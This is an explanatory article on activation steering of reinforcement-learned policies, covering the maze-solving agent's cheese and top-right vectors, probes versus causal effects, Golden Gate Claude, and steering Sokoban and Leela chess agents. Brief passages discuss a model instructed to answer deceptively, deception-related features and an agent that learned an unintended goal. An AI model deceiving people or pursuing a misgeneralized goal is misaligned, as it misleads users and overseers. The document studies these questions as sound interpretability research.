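# Can reinforcement-learning policies still be steered and combined at large scale?

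## How a trained policy is controlled by adding vectors

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does without retraining it. A researcher adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the numbers the network computes partway through, and the rest of the computation runs as usual. In 2023 researchers did this to a small maze-solving agent. Subtracting one vector made it mostly ignore the cheese it normally went for, adding another drew it to the top-right corner, and both effects appeared when the two changes were made together. The agent has 3.5 million parameters, or weights (the numbers that training sets). The leading language models are at least thousands of times larger and undergo far more reinforcement learning. Whether this simple method can steer such models reliably is an open empirical question.

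### Policies, layers and activations

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions with higher rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each available action. The maze agent observes a picture of the maze, and its actions are moves. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model in the same terms. The model observes the text so far, its actions are tokens (words and word fragments), and its policy gives a probability to each possible next token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the aim of training as maximising J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], where θ is the weights and R(s, a) is the reward for answering prompt s with the token sequence a. In reinforcement learning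 with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

A policy network turns an observation into an action through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, transforms it and passes the result on. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are called activations, written h. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, writes the stream at any layer as the encoded input plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Adding a steering vector is therefore the same arithmetic operation that each layer already performs. This doesn't explain why later layers should respond sensibly to a vector that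 the network didn't produce. Steering also worked in the maze agent, which has no such persistent stream.

### Making a steering vector and using it

The simplest recipe needs two inputs that differ in the property of interest. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a language model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer each time, and subtracted. The difference is the steering vector, v. On any later prompt they added it back at the same layer,

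h′ = h + αv,

where the coefficient α sets the strength and the weights stay as they were. With this vector added, the model finished the sentence "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

A single pair of prompts isolates a behaviour imprecisely, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) instead averages the differences in activations over many pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. Averaging should mostly cancel out whatever is specific to one question.

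Alex Turner, who found the maze agent's top-right vector, explains the arithmetic with an imaginary network that has only two activations. They are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) with the cheese removed and nothing else changed. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). Subtracting it from (1, 3) gives (0, 2), the activations without cheese, by definition. The vector therefore has to be tested on another square, where subtracting it no longer simply restores the activations without cheese.

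Suppose the activations there are (2, 1). To see how the change affects the action, suppose also that the remaining layers score the move towards the cheese by adding the two activations, and give the only other move a fixed score of 2. The usual softmax rule then turns these scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the score.

| Coefficient α | Activations h′ | Score of the move towards the cheese | Its probability |
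|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 3 | 73% |
| −0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 50% |
| −1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 27% |
| −2 | (0, −1) | −1 | 5% |

The score falls linearly with the coefficient, while the probability follows an S-shaped curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports this pattern in language models, where the effects are roughly linear for small coefficients and then taper off. Real layers are not a simple sum, though, and a large enough coefficient pushes the activations so far from anything seen in training that the output becomes nonsense. The steering window is the range of coefficients large enough to change the behaviour but small enough to leave the model competent.

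Researchers also do this arithmetic on weights. A task vector τ is a model's weights after training on some task minus its weights before. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) adds it to a model's weights, θ_new = θ + λτ, with λ as the coefficient. Merging builds one model out of several by combining their task vectors or weights, and its main problem is interference. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how specialists trained for different tasks change the same weights in different directions, so averaging cancels part of each change. Merging also requires training the specialists first, and it alters the model permanently. A steering vector takes a few runs of the network to compute, and it stops affecting new computation when the researcher stops adding it.

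### Five claims inside the word "controllable"

The theory behind steering is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, the length along a direction expresses the concept's intensity, and adding directions combines concepts. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah calls the last two properties "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition", and argues that they matter more than whether each concept occupies exactly one dimension. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts work this way, so the activations for an input are approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ; in the weak version, only some do. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one.

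Steering can live with the weak version. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) asks only for approximate linear structure, stable enough that additions have predictable effects. But the hypothesis concerns how a network represents things, and control concerns what it does, so a good deal can go wrong in between. "The policy is controllable" bundles together at least five claims, each with its own test:

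1. Direction: the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations.
2. Effect: adding that direction changes the behaviour, and does so more than a control vector (a random or unrelated one) of the same length.
3. Dose: the effect grows steadily with the coefficient, at least inside the steering window.
4. Composition: adding two vectors together gives the effect of each.
5. Transfer: all of this holds on inputs that played no part in making the vectors.

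A policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. The response to dose, for example, varies by concept, and testing a single coefficient would miss most of that variation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for moral concepts. For care, fairness and sanctity, a straight line accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the response, but for authority and loyalty the same method produced hardly any slope. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found less regular behaviour in a 35-billion-parameter model. Steering for autonomy or deference became more effective as the coefficient increased, then collapsed sharply. Steering for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at middling coefficients and switched the model to a different stable behaviour at high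 ones. For persistence and risk calibration, a larger coefficient only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, without producing a new behaviour in its place.

Two vectors that each work alone can fail when added together. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two effective vectors whose sum steered a model towards an unrelated third task. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) recounts earlier findings that for some concepts the vector produces the reverse of the intended effect. A good average over many inputs can hide such cases, which matters a great deal when steering is used for safety.

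### Why reading a concept doesn't show that the policy uses it

Much of the evidence for directions comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. If a linear probe succeeds, the activations encode that property along a direction. This does not establish that pushing the activations along that direction will change the behaviour.

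*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network in which a probe reads a value perfectly, but changing that value doesn't affect the output. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units. The first computes i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third just k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input (3, 4, 2), the units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit reads i + j perfectly on every input, yet setting that unit to 100 leaves the output at 9. The output depends on i and j only through the second unit, so a steering vector along the probe's direction would do nothing.

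Trained models show the same gap in a milder form. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network built for this purpose) to split the activations into thousands of separate features, then deleted equal-sized groups of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the answer between true and false on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the first two rates were closer, at 12% and 8.5%, while the rate for random features was still 1%. The features that matter most to a probe are therefore a better guide to what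 drives the behaviour than random features, but only somewhat better.

Why the effect should be so variable is easier to see from a formula. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that, for a small push along v, the change in the probability of a concept's tokens is approximately a product of three terms:

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the change in the model's token scores caused by the push, r marks the tokens that express the concept, and the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first term, capacity, is how far the push moves the output in any direction. Responsiveness, σ(r), is small when the context gives the concept's tokens almost no probability before the push. The correlation, called alignment, is positive only if the push favours the concept's tokens over others. J and the probabilities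 both change with the input, so the effect of a fixed vector can change too.

Shafran and Geva measured this on 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity cut the effect by 84%, low responsiveness cut it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it, so that the vector suppressed its own concept. They also found that the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of those available. When they restricted their probes to sensitive directions, the median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes evidently relied in part on directions that have little influence on the output.

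The only way to find out whether the network uses the information a probe finds is to intervene, by adding or removing the probe's direction and watching the behaviour. Amnesic probing removes the direction w by subtracting from the activation h its component along w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If performance drops, the network was probably using the information, though the removal may also have damaged something else. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

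### What "large scale" means

A policy can be large in its number of parameters, in the amount of reinforcement learning used to train it, or in the breadth of tasks it has learned, and these vary independently. People who ask whether steering still works at scale usually mean the number of parameters.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for up to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), and performance rose along a predictable curve. It treated model size as a separate axis. According to the paper, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. *RLVE* (2025) tested breadth by training the same models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, each a different kind of automatically checkable problem. Training on more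 environments gave better results on kinds of problems that were not in the training set. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) further distinguishes between giving an agent more tasks under the same rules and giving it worlds with different rules.

Each of these could affect steering differently. Broad training might help by forcing a policy to reuse a few general concepts, or hurt by forcing it to handle each context separately. Comparing a small model with a frontier one can't separate these effects, because the two differ in all three respects.

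Most published steering studies vary only the number of parameters. Even *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), which is about what RLVR does inside language models, compares its vectors across model sizes. A rare exception is *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which applied one steering method to successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. In the branch trained for reasoning, the steering score was 4.2 after training on example answers, 1.2 after training on preferences between answers, and 6.4 after reinforcement learning. In the branch trained as a general assistant, the scores after the same three stages were 1.8, 0.6, and 0.3. So steerability rose sharply after reinforcement learning in one branch and fell in the other, even though the number of parameters stayed the same. These results cover only one model family and one method,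 and they compare stages of training, not amounts of it.

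## The maze agent and the conjecture drawn from it

The maze agent has only 3.5 million parameters and learned one kind of task over only 200 million time steps. But it learned everything through reinforcement learning, whereas a language model first learns to predict text, so the agent is a purer test of steering a reinforcement-learned policy. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it and 14 other agents to study agents that learn a different goal from the intended one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect the trained network without further training.

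### An agent with two goals

The network receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze. It has 15 convolutional layers, which compute each output from a small patch of the previous layer, and it outputs probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. In training, reaching the cheese ended the episode and earned a reward of 10. The cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top right earned almost the same reward.

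When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes walked past it towards the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 mazes containing a "decision square", a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent that can't walk through walls. The researchers concluded that the policy has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. If so, a vector only has to change the relative strength of goals already in the weights, rather than create a new one.

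### Subtracting the cheese

About halfway through the network, one layer outputs 128 channels. Each is a 16×16 grid laid over the picture, which makes 32,768 numbers in all. To get the cheese vector, the researchers recorded these numbers with the mouse (the agent) on its starting square at the bottom left, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and took the difference. They then subtracted this one vector at every square the mouse visited:

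h′(x) = h(x, cheese) − [h(start, cheese) − h(start, no cheese)],

where x is the mouse's current square. On the starting square, as in Turner's two-activation example, this removes the cheese by definition. On any other square, it does so only if the cheese contributes the same numbers wherever the mouse stands, and nothing in training required that.

The architecture makes this result somewhat less surprising. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring positions, so cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only 100 of the 256 positions in a channel at this layer. If neither the mouse's current square nor its starting square can influence those positions, the cheese's contribution is the same in both cases and the subtraction removes it exactly. The experiment was informative where the mouse and the cheese can affect the same positions, which is true over much of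 the maze.

Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. As a control, adding random numbers of similar size at the same layer made the policy incoherent. The cheese vector therefore had a more specific effect than general damage to the policy.

Langosco's other 14 agents have the same architecture but were trained with cheese in regions from 1×1 to 15×15. Before looking at them, Turner gave 80% odds that subtracting the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven. It worked in 13, although the result was ambiguous for the 2×2 agent, which rarely went towards cheese, and untidy for the 14×14 agent. The exception was the 1×1 agent, which never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to remove. The cheese vector is evidently not a quirk of one training run. But all 15 agents are the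 same size and do the same task, so the check doesn't test whether the subtraction works at larger scale.

### Eleven channels and one number

The researchers looked through the 128 channels by eye and found eleven whose positive values moved with the cheese. To test whether the rest of the network used these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the channels' values with ones recorded in a different maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels evidently also carry something other than the cheese's position.

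The results were less impressive when Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. Overwriting the eleven channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Overwriting eleven randomly picked channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. As predicted, the cheese's location mattered only for the chosen channels, but most of their effect remained when the location was held fixed. The researchers suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions in general.

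A cruder change had a more striking effect. They altered one activation out of 32,768, in channel 55, where real cheese produces values of about 0.6. When they set it to +5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The team scored retargeting by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the target, (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(1/n). Averaged over all the reachable squares of 13×13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. If each correct move had a probability of 0.647, an agent would complete a ten-move path without a wrong move or pause only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time, though an agent that strays may still reach the target later.

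Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must track cheese through other channels too. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in values from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. They could strengthen a competing goal, but they did not remove the agent's trained habit of going to the top right.

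### A second vector, and both at once

The cheese vector was the first edit Turner tried, and attempts to find others in January 2023 failed. The next success came from Peli Grietzer's observation that the agent is drawn more strongly to the top right when a path leads all the way into the corner. In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner opened such a path in a maze, recorded the activations from the starting square, and subtracted the activations for the original maze. Turner had estimated a 30% chance that this first attempt would work. Adding the resulting vector made the agent go all the way to the top-right corner in mazes where it had previously settled in a dead end short of it.

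The top-right vector from one maze also worked in some others. In one of them, the agent moved up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. A top-right vector from a very small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one, probably because the network receives a small maze as a block in the centre of a full-sized image, surrounded by solid wall. The small maze's top-right corner therefore lies near the middle of the image. If so, the vector represents a position in the image rather than the general concept of a corner.

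The two changes also worked together, with effects that Turner described as "roughly additive". To put that precisely, let D(s, t) be the change in the agent's action probabilities when s times the cheese vector and t times the top-right vector are added. The effects are additive if

D(s, t) = D(s, 0) + D(0, t).

The published evidence covers one combination, s = −1 and t = 1, which Mini and colleagues judged by eye from maps of arrows showing where the agent would move. They claim only that the two vectors "sometimes" don't interfere destructively.

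The combination was also easy, because at a fork between the cheese and the corner, removing the pull of the cheese and strengthening the pull of the corner both favour the same turn. Two vectors that pushed the agent in opposite directions or changed unrelated behaviours would have been a harder test. Researchers have since tried such pairs in language models.

### What didn't work

Each vector worked with only one sign. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner. Turner wrote of the second failure, "I wish I knew why." However, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze for the agent trained with a 6×6 cheese region.

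One possible cause is the rectifier, a function used throughout the network that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, z), and z is −1 in an ordinary maze. Adding a vector that raises z by 3 changes the unit's output from 0 to 2. Subtracting the same vector lowers z by 3, to −4, and the output stays at 0. A vector can therefore have a strong effect when added and none when subtracted. This is only a possible explanation, because the team did not trace the actual units.

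The effect also did not grow steadily with the coefficient. In one maze, adding half the top-right vector had a slight effect and adding the whole vector a strong one. At ten times the vector, the main change was that the agent went up more often in the right-hand column. At twenty times, it became much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. Mini and colleagues looked for better coefficients for both vectors but found none that worked appreciably better than adding or subtracting each vector once.

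The top-right vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one it didn't change the behaviour at all. Turner had the impression that retargeting was also harder in small mazes, but when the team measured it for the paper, the score fell as mazes got larger. The choice of layer mattered too. Turner had subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and kept the one that gave interesting results. The successes still stand, but the published vectors were selected through a search, however short.

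### Did the vectors change what the agent perceives or what it wants?

Turner presented the work as changing the agent's goals. Another interpretation is that the vectors change what the agent perceives without changing its goals.

The researchers largely accept this for the cheese vector. In several mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as deleting the cheese from the picture, though in at least one it did not. The vector's limited transfer is stronger evidence. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. This fits a blind spot in one part of the maze better than a general loss of interest in cheese, which would show up wherever the cheese was. It also makes the method less practical. If each vector covers a 5×5 block, hiding cheese anywhere in a 25×25 maze would take about 25 vectors, and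 the operator would have to know where the cheese was to pick the right one.

The top-right vector is harder to judge. Mini and colleagues suggest that the policy tracks the priority of reaching the corner and that the vector raises it. One of Turner's readers replied with a deliberately oversimplified model in which the agent values ending at column x and row y at x + y, plus 10 if it gets the cheese. If the best reachable square near the corner is (20, 12), worth 32, and the cheese is at (12, 14), worth 36, the agent goes for the cheese. If it then perceives an open path to (24, 24), worth 48, it heads for the corner, even though its values haven't changed. The two mazes used to make the vector differed only in whether there was an open path to the corner.

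Another reader pointed out that this would also explain why the vector worked in only one direction. Adding it would create the illusion of a path, but subtracting it would do nothing where there was no such path to remove. A vector for the attraction should have worked in both directions, unless something like the rectifier blocked one of them. The vector from a small maze led the agent to the middle of a larger maze, which fits an imaginary path at a particular place better than a stronger attraction to the corner.

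The perceptual reading is the simpler one for both vectors, though the evidence for the top-right vector is indirect. The distinction matters a good deal for the conjecture Turner drew from these experiments, which is about a model's dispositions, but it may not matter to anyone who only needs to redirect the agent.

### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

The conjecture is that simple vector arithmetic can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. Turner's example is a "niceness vector", which is made from prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies, then added whenever the model runs. Subtracting a vector for reasoning about deception would work the same way.

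Much of the appeal lay in combining vectors. If n vectors combine cleanly and each can be either present or absent, they give 2ⁿ configurations of a model. If each can be absent, or added or subtracted either weakly or strongly, there are five options per vector and 5ⁿ configurations, so ten vectors would give almost ten million. The maze agent had two vectors, but each worked in only one direction and at roughly one strength, so it had about four configurations rather than 25.

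Turner also estimated the probability of a narrower claim, that such editing could quickly remove or modify influences on a language model's decisions, such as a tendency to be nice. The first estimate was 60% in January 2023, after the cheese vector had worked in a few mazes. Turner lowered it to 35% on 4 March because several other vectors had failed in the maze agent, then raised it to 65% five days later, after further results and some reading of related work. Turner noted at the time that the estimate did not mean the editing would work well, deeply or reliably.

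Before publishing any results on language models, Turner asked readers for forecasts. Three of those who replied under Turner's post gave these probabilities:

| Forecast about language models | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing works for at least one vector | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| It works better in larger models, all else equal | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| If edits work well, they also combine | 70% | 80% | 60% |
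| If edits work at all, they are hard to make without substantial loss of capability | 50% | 25% | 25% |

All three readers were confident that something would work, but two were close to undecided about model size. Three people are a small sample, and Turner's team was to settle every question by its own "qualitative judgment". Reader B said the numbers were predictions of the team's verdicts. The readers also guessed which vectors the team would find, and all three rated "speaking French" most likely, at 80% to 95%. The team then spent an hour looking for a French vector in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and didn't find one. A vector for love, which the readers had rated less likely, did work. Systematic comparisons across model sizes came later.

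### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet that turned most conversations to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the alteration as a change to the model's internal activations, made without a special prompt or fine-tuning. Turner returned to the original maze post to claim credit for the prediction, and has since written that the conjecture seems true, also citing steering work on GPT-2 and Llama 2.

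Turner has a fair claim to have seen early that activation steering would carry over to language models. How much of the conjecture the bridge demonstration supports is another question, partly because Anthropic found its vector in a different way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of them with about 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the bridge. They then held it at ten times its highest recorded activation. In symbols,

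h′ = h + (c − f(h))w,

where w is the feature's direction, f(h) its ordinary strength on the current input, and c the value at which they held it. Since f(h) normally lies between zero and the recorded maximum, the amount added varies only between nine and ten times that maximum. In practice this is almost the same as adding a fixed vector with a large coefficient, much as the maze researchers set a number to about nine times its usual value.

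The demonstration therefore supports the part of the conjecture that says adding a vector can change a model's behaviour, since one direction in a production language model did so across a wide range of conversations. It doesn't test whether subtracting one prompt's activations from another's produces such a vector. Turner and colleagues provide better evidence for that method. They used prompt pairs to make text from models including LLaMA-3 and OPT more positive and less toxic, with the best results reported up to then.

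An obsession with a bridge is also not an alignment-relevant property, and the change was not selective, since the model brought up the bridge even where it was irrelevant. Anthropic warned users that the model might behave in "jarring" ways. The company also reported that the same technique can change the strength of features related to deception and dangerous code, which is closer to what Turner had in mind. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A deception feature might represent any of the three, and turning it down would make a model more honest only if it represented actual lying.

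## Agents that play Sokoban and chess

Steering vectors changed where the maze agent headed. An agent that plans several moves ahead should be harder to redirect, because an edit to one step may leave the rest of the plan in place, and the agent may plan again. Researchers have tested this in Sokoban and chess, where a careless move can lose the game.

### A Sokoban agent that plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning alone, without a built-in simulator or search procedure. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one move to the next. The network has three layers, each run three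 times per move, and each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A closely related agent has 1.29 million parameters, little more than a third as many as the maze agent.

Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts, each defined separately for every square. The first is the direction in which the agent will next step onto that square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on future moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode ended.

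Linear probes with 160 weights each read both concepts from a square's own 32 numbers, and did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent evidently stores the plan for each square at the matching position in its memory. When the researchers held the agent still for its first five moves, the plan they read from its memory became steadily more accurate.

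### Forcing the longer route

To find out whether the agent acts on this plan, Bush and colleagues added the probes' own vectors to the memory:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k,

where g(x, y) is the memory at one square and w_k holds the probe's weights for the value k. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. At every step they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had stepped onto it. A second set of levels did the same for the route of a box. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level the long way round.

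Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. The control vectors came from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

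The random vectors were surprisingly good at changing the agent's route, but their results varied widely. In layer 3, five random probes had a mean success rate of 28%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one must have succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short route can sometimes send the agent the other way. The box result in layer 3 is much clearer evidence that the content of the vector matters.

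Here too, success fell when the steering vectors were too weak or too strong. Editing more squares of the long route helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more when steering the agent's route than when steering the box's, so the agent seems to choose its own path largely by avoiding squares.

### Harder levels needed a more precise edit

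Levels with two obvious routes are an easy test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent of the same design and edited its plan on hard levels from a standard benchmark. They report that simple addition wasn't enough there. Instead, they raised the probe's reading to a chosen value c:

h′ = h + max(0, c − h·p) p/‖p‖²,

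where p is the probe's vector and h·p its reading. This is the smallest change that brings the reading up to c. Suppose that ‖p‖² is 4 and that the readings at two squares are −10 and 3. Adding p raises both by 4, to −6 and 7, so the first square still has a clearly negative reading. The precise edit with c = 30 brings both to 30. The researchers also set the readings for the competing directions to zero.

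With this edit, the box went in the intended direction in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5%. For the agent's own steps, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%. A probe for which box the agent would push next predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 74 against 72, but editing along it worked in only 5.5% of cases.

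Editing the agent's box plan seemed to work only when the new direction did not lead straight to a dead end. In most cases, once the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent formed a better one and followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that editing one square leaves contradictory information about the others. If so, anyone who wants a lasting change must either keep editing or change the whole plan at once.

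### The circuit behind the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network. They found that the plan can be read without a probe. The network's three layers have 96 memory channels in total, and 59 hold parts of planned routes. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right.

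The network's weights extend routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes turn mainly when they have to. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge. When two routes start from the same square, their directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections between two such directions, both routes stayed active.

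To check that the path channels matter, they wiped channels' memory at each step. Wiping all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference, because wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the probes. On the more lenient measure, the success rate rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's steps. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Shafran and Geva's ordinary probes had a similar weakness in language models. The success rate for the agent's steps is still low partly because the agent's movement channels have an effect only when it isn't pushing a box, and the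 test also included steps where it was.

Because the routes compete, the plan probably responds unevenly to steering. A push too weak to change which route wins would do little, while a slightly stronger one could switch the whole route. The network's weights were easier to adjust smoothly. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

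### Chess puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies a version that is a transformer with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters, 27 times as many as the maze agent. Its policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head predicts the result of the game. In normal play, a search uses both heads to explore possible continuations, and the engine plays the move that the search visits most.

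Leela learns by playing against itself, but its policy head learns to imitate the search by predicting the share of visits each move received. The game's result affects the policy only through the value head, which guides the search. Leela's policy is therefore a less direct test of reinforcement learning than the Sokoban agent.

The network looks ahead even without search, as Erik Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 on puzzles that it solves. Altering the activations at the square where the winning line's third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. One attention head (a component that moves information between squares) carried information from that square back to the first move's destination.

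To get a move from each layer, Sandmann and colleagues switched off the output of all later layers and passed the result to the policy head. Playing strength rose with depth, from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network. But in some puzzles, a middle layer produced the winning move and the full network produced a different one. The researchers kept only positions that call for looking ahead, which left 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that the network solves.

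The look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting the single link from the third move's square to the first had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other links in the same attention head. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Some of that gap may be due to the puzzles themselves, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten ones. The value head gave a higher value to the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

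In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks the correct move first just before the last operation of the final layer. Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that Leela is trained to imitate, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training target would therefore have favoured the solution over the quiet moves, but such positions probably never came up in training. Most likely, Leela's tendency to play safe, which works well in ordinary games, carries over to positions where it is wrong.

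### Steering against safe play

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues needed a measure of how much the network favours safety. They took hand-written scoring terms from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine, for properties such as king safety and threats. For a term c, the policy's preference is the average change in c over its possible moves:

Δc = Σₘ π(m)[c(sₘ) − c(s)],

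where π(m) is the probability of move m, s the current position and sₘ the position after the move. In the late layers, the preference for protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats went up.

The steering vector is the gradient of Δc with respect to the activations at a given layer, which is the direction in which a small change raises the preference fastest. The researchers averaged it over 10,000 positions from computer games and used no puzzles. They then added or subtracted it at all 64 squares, trying various strengths and layers.

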